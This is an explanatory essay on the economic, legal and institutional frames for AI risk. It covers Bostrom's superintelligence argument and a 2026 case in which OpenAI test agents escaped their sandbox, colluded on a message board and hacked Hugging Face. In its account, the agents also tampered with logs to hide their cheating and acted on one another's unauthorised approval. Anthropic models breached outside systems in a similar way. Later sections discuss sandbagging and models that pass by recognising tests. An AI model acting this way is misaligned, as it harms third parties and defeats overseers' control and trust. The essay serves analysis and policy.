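# Economic, Legal and Institutional Ways of Describing AI Risk

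## What a frame is and what the superintelligence account says

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are the harms that AI systems may cause through accident, misuse or loss of human control. People who study, build or regulate these systems describe the risks in different vocabularies. Some talk about a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human, escaping its makers' control. Safety engineers talk about industrial accidents, and lawyers talk about defective products and careless conduct. Economists talk about unpriced harm to third parties, and financial regulators talk about systemic risk. They are often describing the same companies and software, but each vocabulary leads people to blame a different party and try to fix a different thing.

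### Frames

Social scientists call such a description a frame. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable in order to promote a particular reading of it. A frame can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A single sentence may do several of these, and a text need not do all four.

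Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters presented civil wars abroad as a problem for the United States, traced them to communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side. Readers who accepted the first three steps were likely to accept the fourth. A report on the same war that focused on who owned the land might have led readers to a different remedy, which is why Entman thought that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

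Entman took his evidence that wording influences people from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked subjects to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent took the certain option. When the experimenters described the same two options by the number of deaths, only 22 percent did. The experiment is a purer case than most political argument because its two wordings state identical facts. Rival descriptions of AI risk select different facts and sometimes contradict one another. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader.

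Researchers do not use the word "frame" consistently. Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) traces competing definitions across linguistics, psychology and media studies, and argues that the confusion leads scholars to credit frames with effects they may not have. Entman's four functions are useful because a reader can check a text for them. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) shows how to do this with texts about AI. It codes each text for whether it judges generative AI harmful or both harmful and beneficial, and sorts the recommended remedies into five types, from expanding access to resisting the technology altogether.

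### Fifty-five analogies

An analogy is often the quickest way to frame a new technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. They describe what AI is (a brain, a product), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. For each, Maas noted what it tends to bring to a policymaker's attention. "Black box", for instance, draws attention to opacity and loss of control, and away from the human decisions behind an automated system.

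Maas argues that analogies steer policy at five stages, the earliest of them long before anyone drafts a law:

1. Innovation. By one account the phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
2. Research. A comparison decides which disciplines turn up. Likening software code to legal text encouraged lawyers to study what code does in society.
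3. The regulatory agenda. Campaigners who stressed visceral injuries helped to win support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but the same approach worked less well against "killer robots".
4. Policymaking. Officials who call AI systems "products" will reach for product safety law. That law may miss risks that arise during development, and it fits poorly with damage to fundamental rights that nobody would class as a consumer harm.
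5. Legislation and the courts. Plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics of that comparison preferred an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would suggest fair use or no copyright question at all.

Much of this evidence consists of historical arguments that a phrase mattered, which nobody can test by rerunning events with a different phrase. A 2011 experiment that Maas cites gives some sense of how large the effect of a phrase can be. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than those who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups preferred those policies.

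Maas also holds that an analogy cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. His own court example suggests a stricter test. The comparison of an image generator to a collage fails to the extent that the software does not store compressed copies of pictures. Besides emphasizing certain features, an analogy usually implies factual claims like this one, which readers can check.

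Other researchers classify whole narratives. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues distinguish four: existential risk, acceleration, immediate societal harm, and a balanced view that considers both present and future dangers. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps by reading one manifesto from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to develop without restraint, and the Distributed AI Research Institute starts from the communities that AI already harms. The study found that all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy, which is a global off switch, free markets or community control, respectively. Three texts are a small sample, and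 the study does not try to show how such ideas reach lawmakers.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, using 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found three ongoing debates: whether people design AI from the top down or it emerges from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. Their interviewees adopted frames partly because they found it difficult to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society.

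None of these three schemes has a separate category for accident investigators, insurers or tort lawyers. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, likewise lists pollution, economic and safety metaphors among the subjects that scholars have neglected.

### The superintelligence account

The best-known description of AI risk is the superintelligence account, which holds that the main danger is a system more capable than humans that pursues goals people cannot correct. It starts from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the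 first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built that proviso into a full argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the reconstruction *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Several technical routes lead to machines smarter than people, and intelligent systems can help to improve themselves. Superintelligence within this century is therefore a serious possibility.
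2. Such a system would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, people included, under its control.
3. How intelligent a system is does not determine what it ultimately wants.
4. Whatever it wants, it will probably seek resources, because resources help with almost any goal.
5. It is therefore likely to take control and treat humans as mere means, and a plausible default outcome is the end of human civilisation.

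Bostrom calls this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The argument depends most on steps 3 and 4, both of which Bostrom (2012) had defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. He calls step 3 the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argues that this skill can serve any end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The preference may be irrational, but the man could still plan flawlessly around it. Step 4 is the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent with a long-term goal has reason to stay in operation and to stop others from changing the goal, since being shut down or given a different goal would leave the original one unmet. It doesn't need a survival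 instinct to have these reasons. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because failing to would interfere with other things they want.

Bostrom himself points out a gap in the argument. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a machine a particular goal. Getting from "a superintelligence could have alien goals" to "catastrophe is a plausible default" requires the further claim that developers will probably fail to instil the right goals. Whether they fail depends on engineering and on how much time they have. Step 2 is also disputable because it assumes that intelligence readily converts into power over a world full of people, institutions and other machines. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole account and regard AI as a normal technology.

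By 2023 the conclusion had spread well beyond philosophy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that on 30 May leading scientists and the heads of major AI laboratories signed a single sentence declaring that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. By Entman's measure the sentence is only half a frame, because it defines a problem and ranks its importance but gives no cause or specific remedy. It also never mentions superintelligence. Its brevity probably made it easier to sign, but also means we can infer little from a signature about whether the signatory accepts Bostrom's five steps.

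### From the account to a law

The argument suggests either technical safeguards or slowing or stopping development. Developers could try to contain a superintelligence or shape its goals. Bostrom concludes that containment would fail because the system would probably find ways around it that people had not thought of, so research is needed on giving machines safe goals. Even on his premises, there is an argument against slowing down or stopping, because society may not prepare seriously until a large AI research effort is under way, and starting that effort earlier would leave more time to prepare.

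Campaigners have since turned the second remedy into a demand for a ban. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories ranged from Hinton to the former White House adviser Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban in the United States. Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, require federal approval before deployment, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

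A ban on superintelligence has to define it, and the proposed definitions would cover different systems. The 2025 statement, as quoted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, concerned systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower threshold. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company could break that law with a machine far less capable than the one Good imagined. The campaign group ControlAI backs a British amendment that, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defines superintelligence by its threat to national security, human oversight and international stability.

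Timing is also a problem. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, written by a lawyer, objects to proposals that prohibit whatever AI might lead to human extinction. A rule defined by the final harm cannot apply until the harm has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. Sanders and Casar partly avoid this by banning a capability instead of an outcome, but someone must then show, before a system has tried to overpower humanity, that it could.

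Governments have hesitated on similar grounds. A British minister told the House of Lords that the definition and feasibility of superintelligence are still debated, according to Westminster Brief. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the British government declined to support a bill to ban superintelligence but left room for narrower national security measures. The American bill is unlikely to pass Congress, though a bill's poor prospects are not evidence against the diagnosis.

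Another complaint is that the superintelligence account draws attention away from present harms. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but argues that the focus on superintelligence weakens the governance of powerful models already in use. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the existential-risk narrative an ideological distraction from corporate surveillance and concentrated power. Researchers have run experiments to test whether talk of extinction reduces concern for present harms.

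The critics' case is strongest on definitions and evidence. It is weaker if they mean that the account offers legislators nothing familiar to work with, since a pause, a licensing agency and criminal penalties are all ordinary instruments. It is unusual, though, to demand that the state use them against a machine that nobody has yet built.

### Three terms from economics and law

The main alternatives draw on three older ideas, which a quarry can illustrate.

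An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in its price. When a quarry sells stone to a builder and the dust settles on the neighbours, neither buyer nor seller pays for the harm. Stone is then too cheap, and the quarry digs more than it would if it bore the full cost.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. If a blast at a quarry sends a rock through a neighbour's roof, she must show that the quarry took less care than a reasonable operator would have, and that this caused the damage. If the quarry took reasonable care, she bears the loss.

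Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. American courts commonly apply it to blasting, so if a quarry's blast breaks a neighbour's roof, she need only prove that the blast broke it. The quarry then has a reason to consider how often it blasts as well as how carefully.

### Five questions

These descriptions differ so much that it helps to compare them using the same questions: who is responsible, what counts as harm, what evidence triggers action, who pays, and what the description leaves out.

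In the superintelligence account, a machine causes the harm, but a legislature can only command people and organisations, so the duty falls on the companies that might build the machine and the states that might allow them to. Harm means extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The evidence has to come from theoretical argument and from tests of what a system can do, because once the harm occurred it would be too late to prevent it.

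Nobody would pay damages, because no court would survive the catastrophe to award them. Preventing it would require developers to give up a product and everyone else to give up whatever good that product might have done.

The superintelligence account leaves out almost everything short of catastrophe. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice, for example, the incident matters on this account mainly as a sign that developers cannot yet control their systems. The account does not cover whether the patient should be able to sue.

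## One incident described in several vocabularies

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. The event was minor by the standard of the superintelligence account, but within three months companies, legislators and regulators had given it several different names.

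### What happened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. The models it tested lacked many of the protections in the versions its customers use. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

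In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service and found a way to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month. On 5 July, after the service had broken down, the company opened a security investigation, but the people leading it did not understand the messages. They repaired the service and testing resumed. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. Over the next few days, while searching for answers to their test tasks, they entered a customer's application on another cloud platform and then dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

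Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

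Hugging Face detected the activity and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were involved. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its internal network. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not connect its test with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. The day before, it had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped a test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

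The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Agents also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. At OpenAI, the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, but the company reports no effect on customer data. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

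OpenAI's admission prompted its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

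### Six descriptions

| Description | Who used it | Who or what is at fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident | Hugging Face; OpenAI in July | An attacker, and flaws in software | Repairs, faster detection, AI tools for defenders |
| Loss of control | News agencies; Representative Ted Lieu; OpenAI in August | The AI models | A shutdown capability, closer monitoring, better training |
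| Management's responsibility | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | OpenAI's managers | Companies restrain themselves and remain liable |
| Crime or reckless conduct | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Developers and operators of agents | Criminal penalties and civil liability |
| Possible breach of duties on systemic risk | European Commission | Providers of the most capable models | Formal questions, then enforcement |
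| Insider risk | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | Any company that gives a model access without controls | Limited permissions, records, an emergency brake |

Nadella was writing about advanced AI models in general, while the other five descriptions are about this incident or the series of agent hacks it belongs to.

Hugging Face wrote its first statement in the ordinary language of computer security, referring to an "intrusion" and an "attacker", and reported the matter to law enforcement. It already knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but it understandably but wrongly assumed that an adversary was behind the agents, perhaps someone who had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model. OpenAI later said that no human had directed the agents to attack anyone.

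The repairs were sensible, since a flaw in a server needs fixing whoever exploits it. But they were all to the victim's systems, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and recommended that defenders use advanced models to find weaknesses first. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Commercial models had recently refused to process his company's records of the attack, so its analysts had to use an openly available one. Each company drew a lesson that suited its business, though both lessons may still be true.

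News agencies used a different word, "rogue". A Reuters story, published by FBC News as *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), reported OpenAI as saying that an agent "went rogue". An Associated Press story, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), used the word in its headline. OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not use it, and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. By late August OpenAI had moved towards the agencies' reading, calling the incident a "warning shot" and writing of possible "loss-of-control incidents".

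This description comes closest to the superintelligence account, and some of the evidence fits. Bostrom predicted that an agent with almost any goal would seek resources, and OpenAI found that some agents had set aside their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. The account fits less well with the findings that the agents were after a test result, that they obstructed one another's work, and that some declined to take part. The incident is good evidence that agents can get past controls, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting aims of their own.

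In Congress, Lieu argued that powerful systems can "go rogue". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), he and Representative Moran proposed requiring developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. This incident suggests that OpenAI needed a way to detect what its agents were doing more than it needed a switch. It could stop its tests and began to do so on 19 July, but by then its agents had been active outside the company for ten days without anyone there realising. The bill also includes duties to report certain incidents and to preserve records for investigators, according to Lieu's office.

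According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent rejected the idea that the machines were to blame and called the incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". He also refused what he presented as the laboratories' request for protection from liability. OpenAI's own account partly supports him, because its managers decided which tests to run and which safeguards to leave off. His remedy is less convincing, because saying that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to" leaves the decision with the managers he holds responsible.

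A bill that Hawley and Murphy introduced on 1 October would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley told the Senate hearing that agents are a product and that people who make one recklessly should answer for the damage. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm explained that hacking statutes can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). If nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in, a prosecutor who calls the incident a crime may have nobody to convict under existing law.

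A civil suit is already testing part of this. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

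The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, so an inadequate precaution could be a breach even if the European Commission finds no criminal or large loss. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office has sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agent hacks. Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches models that a company is still testing.

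### The model as an insider

In corporate security, an insider risk is the danger from people who already have legitimate access, such as employees and contractors. In an article on X on 10 October, Nadella proposed treating advanced AI models as insider risks. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his reason was that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, not that models are malicious. Engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code, but they cannot trace a model's behaviour to its training data or internal values in the same way. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take consequential actions.

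Firms already manage powerful insiders by checking identities, limiting what each person may do, keeping logs and containing the damage anyone could cause. Nadella wants equivalent controls on models, kept outside the model so that no model checks its own work and no audit depends on the model under review. He thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and that the company should quickly tell the people affected when something fails. He also thinks that assurances from a model's maker do not relieve the company using it of responsibility.

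In Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), Bloomberg discussed these remarks alongside the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The remarks do apply to OpenAI's part of the Hugging Face case, where agents misused an internal service that OpenAI had given them access to. Records that agents could not alter would also have been valuable, since Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs.

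The insider comparison is much less useful for Hugging Face. It had not deployed OpenAI's agents and could not limit their permissions or stop them mid-task, so to it they were outsiders. Human insiders also differ from agents in ways that matter for control. An employer can deter an employee with dismissal or prosecution, and is unlikely to face 700 employees joining the same break-in within a few days.

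### The agents or the test

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the agents' behaviour or OpenAI's test procedure caused the breach. There is substantial evidence for each.

Part of the problem was procedural. OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally has, and found that this could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The tasks were also part of the problem. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents had no safe way to give up. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed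 on the message board during the incident.

Yet agents behaved differently under the same conditions. Some described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and left the message board alone. Another noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after a second agent posted an approval that neither had any authority to give. A technical barrier would have stopped this agent, whereas the others held back without one.

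Behaviour is even harder to separate from procedure because OpenAI's procedures shaped it. During a training run that contributed to the main model, complex cheating became more frequent and the training rewarded it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test. An engineer could therefore use the same facts to classify the agents' conduct under either "model" or "company".

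Anthropic had to make the same choice about its own incidents, and judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software through which a model works, and alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers want. The label is fair in that nobody had closed the route to the internet and the prompt was false. It fits less well with the four runs involving the oldest of the three Anthropic models. The model's reasoning eventually identified the target as real in each of these runs, but the model never stopped for that reason. The newest model did stop, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports what the models did without classifying the failure.

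The choice of label has practical consequences because a company can correct a faulty test environment in weeks, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will stop when it should. Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose conduct is in question, although the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the OpenAI models' behaviour.

A complete record of the agents' actions would not settle how much OpenAI should have foreseen. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand the significance of what had been going on. Whether the company knew of the danger depends on whether knowledge held by only some of its employees counts as the company's.

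## AI failures as industrial accidents

Researchers who study industrial disasters would count the gap in understanding between OpenAI's teams among the causes of the Hugging Face breach, because they have found that similar gaps contributed to a reactor meltdown and a space shuttle explosion. Some of them now want to judge frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, by the standards of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals.

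### Normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room's instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, so the operators misjudged the reactor's condition and acted on that mistake, and part of the core melted. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced the accident to a combination of four failures.

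Perrow thought two properties made the plant vulnerable. Its interactions were complex, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways the operators could neither foresee nor follow at the time. It was also tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet's patient-safety summary, *Normal Accidents*, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain time once it has started. Many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Looking back in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow writes that small local failures are inevitable in complex systems, and that tight coupling occasionally lets them cascade until the whole system fails. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they result from the way the system is built.

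These two properties also make a system hard to manage. *Book Review*, a review of Perrow's book, says that operators need freedom to act quickly because nobody can predict the interactions, but that tight coupling calls for central control because one operator's action changes another's task. An organisation that meets one of these needs well will probably meet the other badly. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some potentially catastrophic systems, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling. Campaigners against superintelligence want something similar, but Perrow's argument doesn't assume that any machine has goals.

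*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies Perrow's theory to AI risks in which minor failures interact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment must explain the interactions involved. A chatbot that drafts a letter is loosely coupled to the world because the user can read the letter before sending it. AI agents that pass work to one another and act immediately on live systems could be both complex and tightly coupled. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face only partly fits the theory. The agents' interactions were complex, but they were not tightly coupled, because the company could have halted its tests at any time.

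### Safety as a control problem

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains her approach. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and then look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. Engineers either redesign the system so that it cannot enter a hazardous state or add controls that return it to a normal state. The system includes managers, regulators and working habits as well as machinery.

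On this view, an accident can happen even though every component does what its designers specified. Kroll and colleagues mention a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it.

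The Boeing 737 MAX shows what Leveson means by control in an organisation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing fitted larger engines to an existing airframe and added software to compensate for the change in handling. During development Boeing gave the software more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faulty data from that sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed when the pilots could not override it. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had argued to regulators that the system's record in a military tanker was enough evidence of safety, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf.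 A second sensor, better-informed pilots or a more independent regulator might have prevented the crashes.

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the dangers before disasters such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the chemical leak at Bhopal, and that organisations failed to act. They reject the idea that these disasters came from inherently unforeseeable interactions, which puts them at odds with Perrow's more pessimistic reading. The disagreement affects what to do about AI. If the interactions are unforeseeable, some systems should not exist, but if someone usually sees the danger coming, a company can prevent many disasters by listening to its staff. The historical record cannot easily settle the matter, because investigators who know that a disaster happened will find warnings in the files, while organisations that never had one may have similar files that nobody has read.

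Most AI safety work looks too narrow from this perspective. Benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and training that aligns its behaviour with its developers' wishes all concern one component, the model. Kroll and colleagues consider these methods necessary but insufficient. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" in itself and the focus on hypothetical future systems. This rejection does not follow from Leveson's method, because an agent that finds ways around its controls is also part of the system, and an analyst who left it out would be ignoring a hazard.

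### Safety cases and the limits of testing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than on critics. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on one of three arguments.

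Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain a hospital's computers and has to show that the agent will not break into anyone else's. It could make an inability argument, that the agent lacks the skill, which needs evidence about what the agent can do. It could make a control argument, that the hospital's network would stop any attempt, which needs evidence about the network. Or it could make an alignment argument, that the agent is unlikely to try, which needs evidence about how the agent behaves when it has the opportunity.

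Much of this evidence would come from tests, but a run of tests without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 in 1,000, and smaller when *p* is higher. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure.

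An AI agent that fails once in 1,000 requests may not be reliable enough, because at a million requests a day it would fail about 1,000 times a day. To show a failure rate below 1 in a billion, a tester would need about 3 billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial a second. But software is easy to copy, and a developer that ran 1,000 trials at a time would finish in about five weeks. The number of trials is therefore a less serious obstacle for AI than for an aircraft engine.

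The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. The calculation treats each trial as a separate sample of how the system will behave in use. But a model might follow the rules whenever it recognises a test and break them in 1 of every 100 real tasks. It would pass all 3,000 trials, and the tester would report a failure rate at least ten times lower than the true one. With three billion trials, the model would still pass every one and the error would be far larger. Because the model passed every trial by recognising the test, the 3,000 results resemble a single repeated observation of its behaviour under test rather than independent evidence about its behaviour in use.

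More ordinary kinds of dependence cause similar problems. If a tester runs the same 30 tasks 100 times each, the result is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did, may also fail together.

According to Stelling and colleagues, one reason frontier AI differs from older dangerous industries is that advanced models might hide dangerous capabilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or get around the restrictions on their use. A relief valve can stick, but it cannot change how it works because an inspector is present. Barkett and colleagues therefore want developers to treat research into models' internal workings as a precondition for safety. They also recommend releasing systems in stages and requiring evidence of safety before each stage. A staged release provides evidence from real use, but it exposes some users to the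 system before that evidence is available.

### Scoring the developers

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared these frameworks with risk-management practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

The assessment used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention the subject, 50 percent means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 percent means its coverage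 is exemplary. A company scores lower for saying it "may consider" something than for promising to do it. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and NVIDIA (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). The last column of the table below gives the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion.

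| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap between the median and the combined best practices is widest in governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Companies can copy such arrangements from older industries. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the combined best practices reach only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that suitable methods may still be under development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none scored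 above 10 percent on looking for unidentified kinds of risk.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and practice may be better or worse. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing it, although its framework promised to share test results. A company can also earn points for having a process even if the process is poor. SaferAI had helped write the framework for G42, the company that came third. Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. Other scorers count different things and get different rankings. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

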